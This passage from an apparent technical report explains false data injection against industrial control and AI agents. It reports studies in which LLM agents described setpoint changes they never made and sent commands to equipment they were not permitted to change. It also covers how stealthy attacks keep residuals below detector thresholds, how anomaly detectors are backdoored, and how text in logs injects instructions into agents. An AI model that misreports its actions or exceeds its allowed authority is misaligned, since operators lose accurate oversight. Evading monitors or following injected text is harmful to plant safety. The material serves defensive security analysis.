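An intruder with access to a random set of meters needs far more of them than an attacker who can choose which to compromise. With a random 30% of the meters, an undetectable attack existed in about 60% of trials on a 300-bus grid, but in only about 10% on a 118-bus grid. Such an attack almost always existed once the intruder had more than 40% of the meters in the larger grid or more than 60% in the smaller one.

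Liu and colleagues proved that an undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls more meters than there are spare readings, whichever meters those are. The three-meter system has one spare reading, so any two meters are enough. Controlling a single meter doesn't allow an exact attack there, but it allows a small one, because the test has to tolerate noise. Meter 2 alone could be wrong by about 0.4 before the score reached 6.6. Exact attacks have no such limit on the error they can introduce.

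### Nonlinear models

Real grids are not linear, and control centres also use the more accurate AC model, in which readings depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angles. The constants in *H* give way to a set of equations *h*:

*z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*

False readings based on the DC model fit these equations only approximately, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit their effect on large grids. The principle carries over, however. Iranpour and Narimani (2024), in *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems*, write the undetectable change as the difference between the readings of the false state and those of the true one:

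*a* = *h*(*x*_false) − *h*(*x*)

Adding this to *z* again leaves the residual unchanged. The attacker now needs more information, because the right change depends on the current state, whereas in the linear system the same change works in any state. Suppose meter 3 read the product *x*₁*x*₂ instead of the difference. To make *x*₂ appear to rise from 2 to 3, the attacker would have to raise meter 3's reading by 5 if *x*₁ is 5, but by 4 if *x*₁ is 4.

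Every false flow also needs a source and a destination. Iranpour and Narimani therefore confine the changes to a closed zone of the grid and keep the voltages on its border at their true values, so that the total power crossing the border stays the same. If a bus inside the zone has no generator or customer, nothing at that bus can account for a changed flow, so the zone has to grow until it reaches buses that do have one. A single false value can thus require coordinated changes to the readings of nearby meters.

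*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) argues that outsiders may not need exact knowledge of *h* to attack the AC model, although the need for *h* once seemed to protect it. The paper treats each complete set of readings as a point in a space with *m* dimensions. The sets that physics allows form a thin curved surface in that space, and the residual score is the squared distance from the actual readings to the surface. Readings pass if they lie close enough to the surface, however the attacker found them, so an attacker who can learn its shape from past data does not need to know *h* exactly.

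To test this, Xiao and Weng trained a neural network on 1,440 simulated sets of readings for each of six grids, which had 14 to 200 buses. They built the general form of the AC equations into the network but left out the properties of the individual lines. The detector was set to a 5% false-alarm rate, so genuine readings should pass 95% of the time. False readings with changes of the standard size passed 95.1% of the time, which means the detector flagged them about as often as it would flag genuine ones. The pass rate was 97.0% when the change was a tenth as large and 92.4% when it was three times as large.

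The method's mathematical guarantee is weaker than these numbers suggest, because it assumes a network that reproduces noisy readings exactly, which a network that compresses them cannot do. The simulations are better evidence, and they also show where the method fails. The pass rate fell when the network had fewer past readings to learn from. In the 14-bus grid, it dropped sharply once the attacker controlled fewer than a critical number of meters. A stolen copy of a historian would therefore give an outsider the missing knowledge, but not access to the meters.

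### Replay attacks

State estimation as described so far checks one moment at a time. A room or a tank also has a history, and its next reading depends on its last one and on what the equipment has done since. For a water tank with base area *A*, the level *h* changes with the inflow and outflow during each second:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (inflowₖ − outflowₖ) / *A*

A detector can use such an equation to predict the next reading, *ŷ*ₖ, and compare it with the actual reading, *y*ₖ. The difference is again called a residual, *r*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ.

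In a replay attack, the attacker records readings during a normal period and plays them back while the process behaves differently. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, hid its effects this way. The attacker doesn't need a model of the process, because real recorded readings have plausible values and rates of change and are consistent with one another.

A replayed recording cannot respond to current events. If the agent in the frozen-food store stops the compressors tonight, the temperature reading should start to rise, but a recording from a night when they kept running stays at −24 °C. A detector that receives the agent's commands as well as the temperature would find a growing residual. Watermarking, a defence described later, adds small random changes to the commands to make this test more reliable. If only some sensors are replayed, their readings also no longer match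 the true readings from the others.

### Slow bias and the cumulative-sum test

An attacker can avoid that problem by adding a slowly growing error to the true reading. The altered reading still responds to every command. Each increase in the error is too small to distinguish from noise, so a test that uses only the latest residual never raises an alarm.

The usual answer is to add the residuals up. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero:

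*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − *δ*)

The test raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The allowance *δ* is a little larger than the average residual in normal operation. Without it, ordinary noise would keep increasing *S* and eventually trigger a false alarm at every plant.

In an invented example, a cold room's temperature is read every minute, and a test subtracts an allowance of 0.02 °C from each residual and adds the result to a running total, with a threshold of 0.5 °C. If a fault produces a residual of 0.12 °C every minute, the total grows by 0.1 °C each time and passes the threshold in the sixth minute. A test that checked each residual separately against a limit of 0.5 °C would miss the fault.

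If the attacker keeps every residual at or below the allowance, |*r*ₖ| − *δ* is never positive, so no step can increase *S*. The total starts at zero and stays there however long the attack lasts, whatever the value of *τ*.

Small errors can still add up. If the detector predicts each reading from the previous one, it bases every prediction on a reading that is already false. An attacker who always reports 0.02 °C less than the prediction reaches an error of 7 °C after 350 minutes, while *S* stays at zero. The detector could instead simulate the room without using the readings, but small modelling errors would then accumulate in the simulation.

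The attacker in this example replaces the readings and so controls the exact size of each residual. An attacker who can only shift a signal, for instance with radio interference, has to keep the shift small enough that the noise already in the signal doesn't push the residual past the check's limit.

### Damage per unit of time

An informed attacker can always stay below the threshold, so the detection rate, the usual measure of a detector, is zero at every setting and can't be used to compare detectors. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed a different measure in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and they calculate how far that attacker can push a chosen quantity per unit of time without triggering an alarm. They plot this against the average time between false alarms.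 If two detectors have the same false-alarm level, the better one is the one that limits the attacker to a smaller push per unit of time.

The time between false alarms is a clearer measure than a percentage, which can mislead. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means an alarm about every 17 minutes if the test runs every second, but only about every six weeks if it runs every hour.

Urbina and colleagues first experimented on a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. One stage doses the water with acid to hold its pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage filters and pipes. Their first attack reported a pH that was too high, so the pump kept adding acid, and every detector caught it. They then tailored the false readings to the detectors. The attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH below 5 unnoticed when the detector used the most detailed model of the process, but less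 than three when it used either of two simpler models. No model prevented the damage if the attack went on long enough.

In another stage, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the water. The controller closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to hide an error of 0.3 metres. When the detector tested each residual separately, attacks of about 40 minutes spilled a large amount of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause frequent false alarms. The cumulative-sum test prevented the overflow at a setting that produced one false alarm every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues call that rate tolerable, but it means eight or nine false alarms a day for a single tank, and a plant with hundreds of such loops would have at least one a minute.

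They also recorded network traffic at a working American water utility with more than 100 PLCs and calculated what attacks on the recorded signals could have achieved. The cumulative-sum test again limited the attacker to smaller undetected changes. A model that predicted each signal partly from a closely correlated one did the same, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two. But when they reviewed earlier research, they found that most proposed detectors tested each residual on its own.

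Many controllers have an integral term, which keeps increasing the correction for as long as an error remains. In a simulation of grid frequency, this term eventually cancelled a hidden attack that forged commands to the equipment. It gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings because, as in the frozen-food store, the controller can only bring the reading back to the setpoint, even when that reading is false.

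### Covert attacks

An attacker who controls both the readings and the equipment can remove the residual completely. Suppose an extra, hidden command *v* changes the temperature by an amount *g*(*v*). In a linear process this change simply adds to the effects of the normal commands, so the attacker subtracts it from the reading:

reported *y* = true *y* − *g*(*v*)

The attacker sends a hidden command and reports the value the sensor would have shown without it. Urbina and colleagues describe this as a special case that defeats their own detectors. An attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can show exactly the response the detector expects while driving the process to any unsafe condition.

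Control theorists call this a covert attack. It goes beyond a semantic attack because the attacker also forges commands. The attacker needs access to every relevant sensor and actuator, and a good model of how the process responds. If an AI agent makes the decisions, the attacker may not need to forge the command. In the frozen-food store, a detector that accounted for the agent stopping the compressors would predict a rise of 3 °C, and the readings would show that rise because a constant error does not alter the size of the change.

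### Detectors trained on normal data

When a process has no written equations, engineers can train a neural network on its normal data. One common design, the autoencoder, compresses all the readings into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the readings from those numbers. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. This is still a residual test, with a learned model in place of *H*.

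Xiao and Weng tested their false grid readings against a learned detector as well as the chi-square test. Between 94.6% and 98.4% of the readings passed the learned detector, slightly more than passed the chi-square test at every size of change. Xiao and Weng attribute the difference to the learned detector making no direct use of the physical equations.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba et al., 2020) examines how many readings an attacker has to change to conceal an attack. It uses two water distribution datasets, BATADAL from a simulated network and WADI from a physical testbed. On WADI, altering 4 of the 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall, the share of attack data it correctly flagged, from 0.68 to 0.12. False readings produced without access to the detector also worked against three types of neural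 network.

Replay did much worse in the same study. If the attacker could replay fewer than 95% of the readings, alarms increased instead of decreasing, because the recorded values did not match the live ones. A few readings fitted to the plant's current state hid the attack better than a large but incomplete recording.

Most of these attacks aim for a quick and visible failure such as an overflow. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope, Yang and two co-authors (2026) studied slow damage to water treatment. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train several cooperating attack programs. The programs learned to time their actions to lower water quality slightly and wear out equipment such as valves and pumps early, without alerting AI-based detectors. The researchers report that the attacks blended in with normal operation in an "industry-level setup",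 which is a test environment, not a working plant.

Wear is difficult to catch with anomaly detection. A valve that opens a few more times a day than it needs to makes only normal movements, but over months the extra movements damage it. A maintenance record that counts movements could reveal the problem even if a detector that analyzes minutes or hours of data does not.

### The consistency limit

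These results all occur because no type of detector can distinguish an attack from normal operation when both give it the same data. A check computes a result *D*(*s*) from data *s*, which may include readings, commands and past records. If the attacker can make *s* identical to the data of some normal situation, *D*(*s*) is identical too. If the data are noisy but have the same distribution during an attack as in normal operation, the check's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

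A better algorithm helps only if the readings are still inconsistent, and otherwise the check needs different data. In the worked example, this could come from a fourth meter that also measures *x*₂, over a connection the attacker doesn't control. The readings would then be 5, 3, 2 and 2. No pair of values fits all four, so the score rises from zero to 60, well above the 1% threshold of 9.2 for two spare readings. If the attacker also gains access to the fourth meter and changes its reading to 3, the score returns to zero.

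### Why real attacks are harder

The theorem assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge, and a small error in that knowledge limits the size of the shift the attacker can fake. In the three-meter example, an attacker might wrongly believe that meter 3 falls by only 0.8 when *x*₂ rises by 1. To fake a rise of 1, the attacker sends the readings 5, 3 and 2.2, which pass with a score of 1.3. To fake a rise of 3, the attacker sends 5, 5 and 0.6, which set off the alarm with a score of 12. With this error, any shift greater than about 2.2 fails.

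False readings can stop matching the rest of the data overnight if a line is taken out of service. A mismatch can also occur if the attacker forgot or couldn't reach one meter, or if a false value arrives a few seconds after the readings it should match. The attacker also has to keep the false data consistent for as long as the attack lasts, while demand, weather and operators' decisions keep changing the actual state of the system.

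The experiments leave out many of these difficulties. The grid results come from simulations, often with full knowledge of the system, and Urbina and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything, to find the worst case. Their work on the real utility used recordings rather than the running plant. The results show that these checks have a limit but give little indication of how often a real intruder could reach it.

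Operators are a further obstacle for attackers. Liu and colleagues pointed out that control-room staff usually take part in decisions and that experienced ones may notice when something is wrong. An operator might know that a factory is closed for a holiday and question a reading that shows it drawing full power. The attacker's calculation doesn't account for that knowledge because it is not in *z* or *H*. An automated controller or AI agent can use it only if someone has included it in the data.

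## How false data steer AI models and agents

The effect of a false reading that passes the plausibility checks depends on the system that uses it. A simple controller turns one reading into one command. An AI model may combine hundreds of readings with forecasts and years of records, and an agent built on a large language model also reads text. False data can therefore reach an agent's decision by four routes: through the inputs the model receives while it runs, the records it was trained on, the numbers the agent's tools return, or text the agent follows as an instruction.

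### A false input to a working model

A learned policy is a model trained to turn a description of the current state, *s*, into an action. If an attacker adds an error *a* to the description, the action becomes

*u* = π(*s* + *a*)

A perfectly trained policy can still do harm when the falsified data, *s* + *a*, describe a state the plant could be in, because the policy chooses the right action for that state instead of the plant's actual state, *s*.

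Suppose a policy in the frozen-food store decides how long to pre-cool the room before an evening when electricity is expensive. It chooses one hour if the forecast is 22 °C outside and three hours if it is 32 °C. If an attacker changes a forecast of 32 °C to 22 °C, the room gets only one hour of pre-cooling on a hot day. More training wouldn't help, since one hour is the correct choice for 22 °C.

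Other attacks exploit a weakness in the model. The attacker calculates which tiny change to the input would alter the output most, even if the change means almost nothing physically. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 papers, describes a method by Jia and colleagues that also passes the altered values through a rule checker, so that they still obey the plant's physical rules. A more robust model would help against attacks of this kind.

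An attacker who wants the policy to take a particular action has to know how it responds. According to the survey, attackers can send a model many queries, train a copy on its answers and use the copy to plan further attacks. The survey also cites Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who observed that real power grids rely mainly on physics-based algorithms, so grids may have fewer learned policies to attack than the amount of research suggests.

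In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) measured how often wrong inputs lead to unsafe actions in a simulated rural grid where three learned models work in a chain. A forecaster predicts demand and renewable output, an estimator calculates the voltages, and a dispatcher, a very small language model, controls the batteries and decides how much renewable output to cut. The dispatcher accepts the other two models' numbers without checking them. They corrupted these numbers with wrong units, inverted signs, swapped locations, old values and slow drifts. Of 257 episodes with corrupted forecaster or estimator numbers, only 3 led to an unsafe action.

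That is about 1%, which is closer to an accident rate than to an attacker's success rate. The program drew its errors at random from fixed types, whereas an attacker could choose the location, size and timing that would do the most damage. Most of the unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's message, where no later model could reduce them. In the worst case, a wrong unit or scale pushed seven buses above the limit of 5% over normal voltage, with the highest at 6.7%.

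### Poisoned training data

A model that learns what is normal from a plant's records also learns from any false records among them. Researchers call this poisoning. Its effect can outlast the attack, because correcting the live readings doesn't fix a model already trained on false ones. Someone has to find the bad records and retrain the model without them.

One form of poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden rule that causes a model to make errors only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems*, Kim, Kim and Euom built a backdoor into an anomaly detector, using recorded data from a water-treatment test plant. They chose two flow meters whose readings normally rise and fall together. To create the trigger, they made these readings move in opposite directions in about 100,000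 of 449,919 samples and adjusted a tank level to match the new flows. They retrained the detector on 80% of the altered samples and tested it on the rest. The detector classified the trigger as normal in 68.5% of cases, although flows that move in opposite directions would usually suggest a broken sensor or an attack.

The detector's overall accuracy fell from 96.9% to 88.2%, a large drop for a hidden attack. A plant that tests every retrained model on trusted data might notice it. The paper describes its data as normal operation in one place and as recorded under attack in another, so the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The attack also required changing about 22% of the samples, and a real attacker would need extensive access to the historian or the training files to do that.

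Slow drift needs no trigger. Many plants update their models regularly because equipment ages and seasons change, and an attacker can move the readings slowly enough that each update treats the change as part of this process. An invented detector shows how. It keeps a baseline *μ*, the temperature it considers normal, and moves the baseline part of the way towards the reading *y* every day:

*μ*ₖ₊₁ = *μ*ₖ + *λ*(*y*ₖ − *μ*ₖ)

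A detector raises an alarm if a reading differs from its baseline by more than 1 °C. With an update rate of *λ* = 0.1, the baseline closes a tenth of the gap each day. If an attacker shifts the reading by 0.05 °C a day, the gap stops growing at 0.5 °C, because the baseline then moves by 0.05 °C a day too. The alarm never sounds, and after 140 days the reading is wrong by 7 °C.

A smaller *λ* would catch this attacker, but the detector would also adapt more slowly to real changes and raise more false alarms. In their survey, Kim and colleagues warn of this kind of long-term poisoning in industrial models that receive continual updates. They add that federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of raw data, is vulnerable to a malicious participant, particularly when the sites' data differ a lot. Honest updates then differ too, which plausibly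 makes a malicious one harder to detect.

Slow drift is hard for a learned checker to detect even without retraining. Bahi and Masrur trained a verifier to find wrong numbers in the messages between their grid models and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the training included examples of slow drift, the verifier's score for drift ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 across runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Leaving those examples out of the best run reduced its score to 0.24.

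### Numbers that a tool returns

A language-model agent gets most of its information about a plant through tools. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The agent receives its instructions, writes a request to a tool, and gets the result back as text in the same working memory that holds the instructions. It then decides its next step.

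An AI agent usually receives a tool result such as "room temperature −24 °C" without the sensor's calibration history or any measure of its reliability. The agent has no senses of its own, so it can only compare the number with other text, and it needs a reason to do so. Hatami and colleagues count tools among an agent's trust boundaries, the points where data from outside its control enter.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) examines how AI agents handle misleading data from a real air-handling plant of the kind that keeps industrial dry rooms dry. One of the plant's dew-point sensors reads too high, so its operators don't base judgments on it. Joo and Kim built nine tasks from the plant's records, each with a trap, a plausible mistake that the data could lead an agent to make. In one task, the label of a humidity reading suggests the wrong location.

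Four language models, with 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters, attempted the tasks. When they had only the names, units and quality flags that the plant's display shows, they avoided the main trap in 60.5% of trials. When the prompt also described how the operators had verified each sensor, which faults it had and how the equipment fitted together, the rate rose to 80.2%. The improvement is uncertain because there were only nine tasks, and its 95% confidence interval is 3 to 38 percentage points.

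One task came from an incident in which a humidity reading held at 0% triggered a series of shutdowns. The plant's rules treat such sensors as unreliable below about 5%. Agents earned full marks for naming the trigger when the lesson from that incident was in their prompt, but a third of the marks when it was only in a journal they could search.

The results of these tasks show how much the models' judgment of a reading depended on what someone had told them about it. Relying on such information is a poor defence against a new attack, because the operators would have no record of a fault in the sensor. The results are not attack success rates, since nobody falsified a reading in these tasks.

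### Text that works as an instruction

An agent's tools also return text that people have written, such as maintenance notes, equipment labels and log entries. An attacker who can write in one of these fields can add an instruction to the agent, for example to ignore alarms from a certain room. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it, without ever communicating with the agent directly. Product datasheets can also contain such text, and the section on manufacturing describes a case.

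Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shared working memory. Markers separate the operator's instructions from the tool results, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and nothing in its design gives the operator's part special authority. A sentence in a log can therefore draw the model's attention away from the operator's instructions. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 20 studied indirect injection, some of it through log files or an agent's stored memory.

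They also tested eight defences and found none that protected the agent well while keeping it useful and fast. Some increased the cost to as much as three times the baseline. Others caused so many refusals that the agent couldn't do complex work.

Many defences perform better in standard tests than they would in a plant. Standard tasks tend to put everything the agent needs in the user's request, so a defence can do well by making the agent ignore whatever its tools return. In a plant, an operator might tell the agent not to pause the cooling if the night log records a damaged door seal. The agent then has to base its decision on the log, and a defence that prevents this would make it miss the damaged seal.

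### Why instruction filters miss a false number

An instruction filter checks text for attempts to direct the agent. A reading of "−24 °C" contains none, whether it is true or false, so the filter lets it through.

Stronger defences separate the agent's plan from the data it reads. For example, the agent might plan in advance to read the temperature, predict its value after three hours, and pause the compressors only if the prediction is −18 °C or below. Text in a log can then no longer add a step to the plan, but a false reading of −24 °C still leads to a pause because the plan makes the decision depend on the reading.

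False statements in prose pass IT security checks in the same way as false sensor data. A false note that a technician replaced the door seal yesterday contains no instruction, but it may lead an agent to treat a longer pause as safe.

### Stable but unsafe gains

An AI agent can also set how a controller responds to its readings by choosing its gain, the number by which the controller multiplies a deviation to calculate its correction. With a gain of 10, a cold-room controller might raise compressor power by 10 percentage points for each degree above the setpoint. A controller that handles several quantities at once uses a table of gains, *K*.

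Engineers usually choose and test gains in advance. *Stable but Unsafe* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) covers systems in which an AI agent changes the gain *K* while the process runs. An intruder could replace the gain on its way to the controller, but authenticating that connection would prevent this. If false information leads the agent itself to choose a bad gain, the sender and the message are both genuine. This second case is a semantic attack, although it ultimately changes the controller's formula rather than its readings.

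An obvious safeguard is to accept only gains that keep the system stable. In a linear model, the deviation *x* changes from one step to the next according to

*x*ₖ₊₁ = (*A* − *BK*)*x*ₖ

where *A* describes how the system behaves without control and *B* how it responds to commands. The safeguard computes the spectral radius of *A* − *BK*, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If the result is below 1, every deviation eventually dies away, but it may grow a great deal first.

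An invented system with two deviations, *p* and *q*, shows how this happens. At each step, *q* shrinks to 0.9*q*, and *p* becomes 0.9*p* + 10*q*. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the system passes the stability test. If it starts with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, *p* is 10 after one step and 18 after two. It peaks at 38.7 after nine steps and falls to 0.03 by step 100. If *p* is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, the car would leave the road long before the deviation died away.

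Eslami and Yu tested the idea on a simulated vehicle with four state variables, including sideways speed and roll angle, and two commands, front and rear steering. With the original gain, the spectral radius was 0.854, and a disturbance could grow to at most 3.07 times its original size. They then searched 1,000 random changes to the gain for the one that let a disturbance grow most while still passing the check. With that change, the spectral radius was 0.908, and a disturbance could grow to 244.3 times its original size within one second.

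In another test, the attack changed the gain by a small step every second. The system became unstable after 138 seconds, and every gain before that had passed the check. A residual test wouldn't have revealed either attack, because the program that estimates the vehicle's state receives the same commands as the vehicle. The gain therefore doesn't affect the program's prediction error, even at the peak.

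The result shows that a stability check alone does not usefully limit the danger, but because the model is linear, 244 does not estimate how far a real vehicle would swerve. Eslami and Yu suggest also computing the peak and rejecting any gain that exceeds a maximum. They did not test an AI agent, so it is still unknown how easily false information could lead one to choose such a gain.

### False pictures that no attacker made

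An agent can also misjudge the state of a plant even when every sensor is accurate. In 14 runs, Joo and Kim let agents change setpoints on the live air-handling plant to bring a dew point or a temperature into a target band. The agents succeeded in 12.

The models' reports were less reliable than their control. Joo and Kim checked each factual claim against the prompt and the tool results of the same turn. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, 24% to 68% of the claims in a run had no support in either. With gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model that read the plant's data in every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. The two models' results aren't directly comparable, because gpt-5.6-sol did only the dew-point task and was also the main judge of the claims. A second judge model gave closely matching shares from run to run.

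In at least four of the runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. One agent sent no command for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't changed, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant.

An operator who read only those reports would have a false picture of the plant, and securing the sensors or the network would not correct it. In two runs, the researchers' program included the current readings in every prompt and repeated the request for a tool call whenever the agent answered without one. The unsupported share was 31% to 38% in these runs, compared with 47% to 59% in comparable runs without this help, though the runs with help were also shorter.

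Bahi and Masrur's grid models also made mistakes without injected errors. Only 0.46% of the forecaster's claims about demand were wrong by more than the allowed tolerance, but each message contains many claims, so 17.3% of its messages included at least one such error. All the meters were working, and the next model in the chain received the wrong number with no sign of uncertainty.

A stored copy of the raw readings can help an investigator distinguish these cases from an attack. If the historian holds the correct value but the agent reported a different one, the error arose in the agent. If the historian holds the same wrong value, the investigator has to look for the source further back, towards the sensor.

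### Explanations based on false data

An agent's explanation based on *s* + *a* can give the agent's reasons accurately and still be wrong about the plant, so it may mislead operators who expect it to reveal that something is wrong. In the one setting tested in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026), language models explaining a grid agent's decisions repeated the falsified picture of demand without flagging it.

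An agent's explanation may not match its action. In 0.36% of time steps in Bahi and Masrur's simulation, the total cut in renewable output that the dispatcher reported differed from the cut its settings produced. Comparing the reported cut with the settings exposes this error, but a false sensor reading is harder to detect because the explanation and the action agree.

Explanations are more useful if they give the source and time of each reading, because an operator can then check the reading against a separate instrument. Some of Joo and Kim's agents looked up facts about the plant through query tools, which left a record of every entry they read. An operator can use such a record to trace a statement to the entry it came from, although the entry may still be false.

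### What AI changes compared with a conventional controller

False data can do harm without any AI. The frozen-food store was already too warm before the agent switched anything off. The agent made the damage worse because it had the authority to stop the compressors for hours.

A conventional temperature controller may depend on one sensor and one setpoint. An agent that also reads prices, weather forecasts and maintenance notes gives an attacker more places to insert false data. But the attacker also has to keep more data consistent if the agent or another program compares them.

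An agent may also try to use more authority than its task requires. Joo and Kim gave their agents a goal but didn't tell them which setpoint they were allowed to change. Of the 61 commands that reached the plant's safety software, 15 were for setpoints the agents weren't allowed to change, usually ones that the plant's documentation links to the goal. The software rejected these 15. A conventional controller wired to a single valve can't send commands to other equipment.

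AI agents can be much faster than the operators whose work they take over. An operator's delay gives someone time to check a reading, for example by phoning a warehouse to ask about the temperature. Agents are not faster than the equipment they direct, however. Hatami and colleagues mention protection relays with a 4-millisecond cycle, while the models in Bahi and Masrur's grid made decisions every 15 minutes.

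An agent's main advantage over an ordinary controller is that it can look for more evidence. The controller reads a second sensor only if an engineer has programmed it to. An agent with suitable tools can decide to query another sensor, read the repair history or ask a person to take a measurement.

In Joo and Kim's tests, the agents often didn't use that ability. They searched the operating journal in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, although it contained records of the incidents they were diagnosing. When the agents were given a different set of tools for looking up facts about the plant, GLM-5.2 used them in all 27 trials and EXAONE-4.5-33B in 2 of 27. A plant that wants a second measurement before a risky action therefore has good reason to make that measurement a fixed step in the procedure.

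## Cold chain: hidden and invented temperature excursions

A cold chain is the series of refrigerated stores and vehicles that takes food or medicine from producer to customer. The person who receives a load has rarely travelled with it, so they use a temperature record to decide whether to accept it. An excursion is a period outside the permitted temperature range. False data can hide a real excursion, so that spoiled goods reach customers, or show one that never happened, so that someone throws good stock away.

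### How companies monitor a load

Many refrigerated medicines have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. The UK medicines regulator's *Refrigerated medicinal products, part 2* (MHRA Inspectorate, 2016) recommends calibrated probes that record the entire journey. Wholesalers keep these data for five years and review the record of each consignment. The usual instrument is a data logger, a small recorder that travels with the goods and saves a reading at fixed intervals. Some systems also send readings to a cloud dashboard. The monitoring company ELPRO sells one such system, which tracks a product's "stability budget", the total time it may spend outside its normal range.

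Refrigeration controllers are a second source of temperature readings in warehouses and supermarkets. Claroty's *Chilling Discoveries* explains that a field controller on each refrigeration unit reads the probes and runs the compressor and fans. A supervisory controller manages many of these units, gives staff remote access and keeps the temperature records that regulators require. The same machine may therefore control the cooling and store the records used to check it. Guidance published by VVKT, Lithuania's medicines agency, calls for large cold rooms to have a recorder that measures the temperature of the load and keeps running for 48 hours in a power failure.

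Practice can fall well short of this. Pearce (2026), in *Heatwaves, temperature control and veterinary medicines*, writes that UK inspectors too often find temperature monitoring in vets' vehicles absent or wholly inadequate. If a vehicle has no thermometer, an excursion can stay hidden without anyone falsifying data.

If the record shows an excursion, staff decide whether to release the load, send it to a nearer cold store or destroy it. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service advises them to download the logger's data to judge how serious the excursion was, so the alarm and the evidence for overruling it come from the same logger.

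An AI agent could do parts of this work, such as predicting which lorry will arrive too warm, rerouting it or recommending release. There is little documentation of agents doing so. The MHRA assumes in its guidance that people review the records, and a dashboard can track a stability budget with only a running total. But the agents that Joo and Kim tested changed setpoints on a live air-handling plant, so similar work in a cold store is technically feasible.

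### Why an invented excursion is hard to disprove

If a lorry's cooling fails for half a day while its logger keeps reporting 5 °C, the receiver releases the load. A vaccine that has lost its potency may look the same as a good one, and the harm reaches patients later, when few people would think to check the lorry.

In the opposite attack, the load stays at 5 °C but the record shows 16 °C, so staff who follow the rules quarantine or destroy the load. In a hypothetical scenario where an agent automatically sends warm loads to the nearest cold store, an attacker could also use a false reading to choose where a shipment goes, for example to steal it.

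A separate thermometer would have exposed the error in the frozen-food store, but it can settle a dispute about a lorry's past temperature only if it was in the lorry at the time. While the temperature is in dispute, the rules favour destroying the goods. According to the MHRA Inspectorate, many wholesalers never resell refrigerated medicines that a customer returns, and set them aside for a disposal company. A wholesaler that wants to resell them must be able to show "full knowledge" of how they were stored while they were away.

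### Mean kinetic temperature

A few warm hours don't always ruin a medicine. Most chemical reactions speed up with temperature, so an hour at 14 °C does more damage than an hour at 5 °C, and an ordinary average understates it. Mean kinetic temperature (MKT) is the constant temperature that would have caused the same degradation over the same period. Vaisala's *Mean Kinetic Temperature in GxP Environments* quotes the definition from an international drug-stability guideline, which refers to a formula that J. D. Haynes published in 1971:

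*T*_MKT = *B* / (−ln[(e^(−*B*/*T*₁) + e^(−*B*/*T*₂) + … + e^(−*B*/*T*ₙ)) / *n*])

*T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the readings in kelvin (Celsius plus 273.15). *B* is the activation energy divided by the gas constant. The activation energy measures how strongly the reaction depends on temperature. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, uses a default of 83.144 kJ per mole. Dividing this by the gas constant, 0.0083144 kJ per mole per kelvin, gives *B* = 10,000 K.

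Take a day with twelve hourly readings at 5 °C (278.15 K) and twelve at 14 °C (287.15 K). The exponents are −35.952 and −34.825, so degradation runs e^1.127, or 3.09, times as fast in the warm hours. Averaged over the day, it runs 2.04 times as fast as at a steady 5 °C. The constant temperature with that rate is

10,000 / (35.952 − ln 2.04) ≈ 283.8 K

or about 10.6 °C. The ordinary average is 9.5 °C.

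The limits come from USP's "controlled cold" category, which Sensitech's *Why are USP &lt;659&gt; Packaging and Storage Requirements Important?* summarises. Sensitech makes data loggers. The temperature may rise as high as 15 °C for no more than 24 hours, as long as the MKT does not exceed 8 °C, and it may never fall below 2 °C. Applied to the example, the rule gives these results:

| True temperature | Record | MKT of the record | Result |
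|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 5 °C, 12 at 14 °C | Accurate | 10.6 °C | Fails on MKT |
| The same | 5 °C throughout | 5 °C | Passes |
| The same | Every reading 3 °C too low | 7.7 °C | Passes |
| 5 °C throughout | One hourly reading of 16 °C | 5.9 °C | Fails on the 15 °C limit |

An attacker can hide this excursion without replacing the whole record, by adding a steady error of 3 °C, and can invent an excursion by falsifying a single reading. A wrong calibration constant could produce the steady error, and so in principle could radio interference of the kind that Tu and colleagues aimed at vaccine thermometers.

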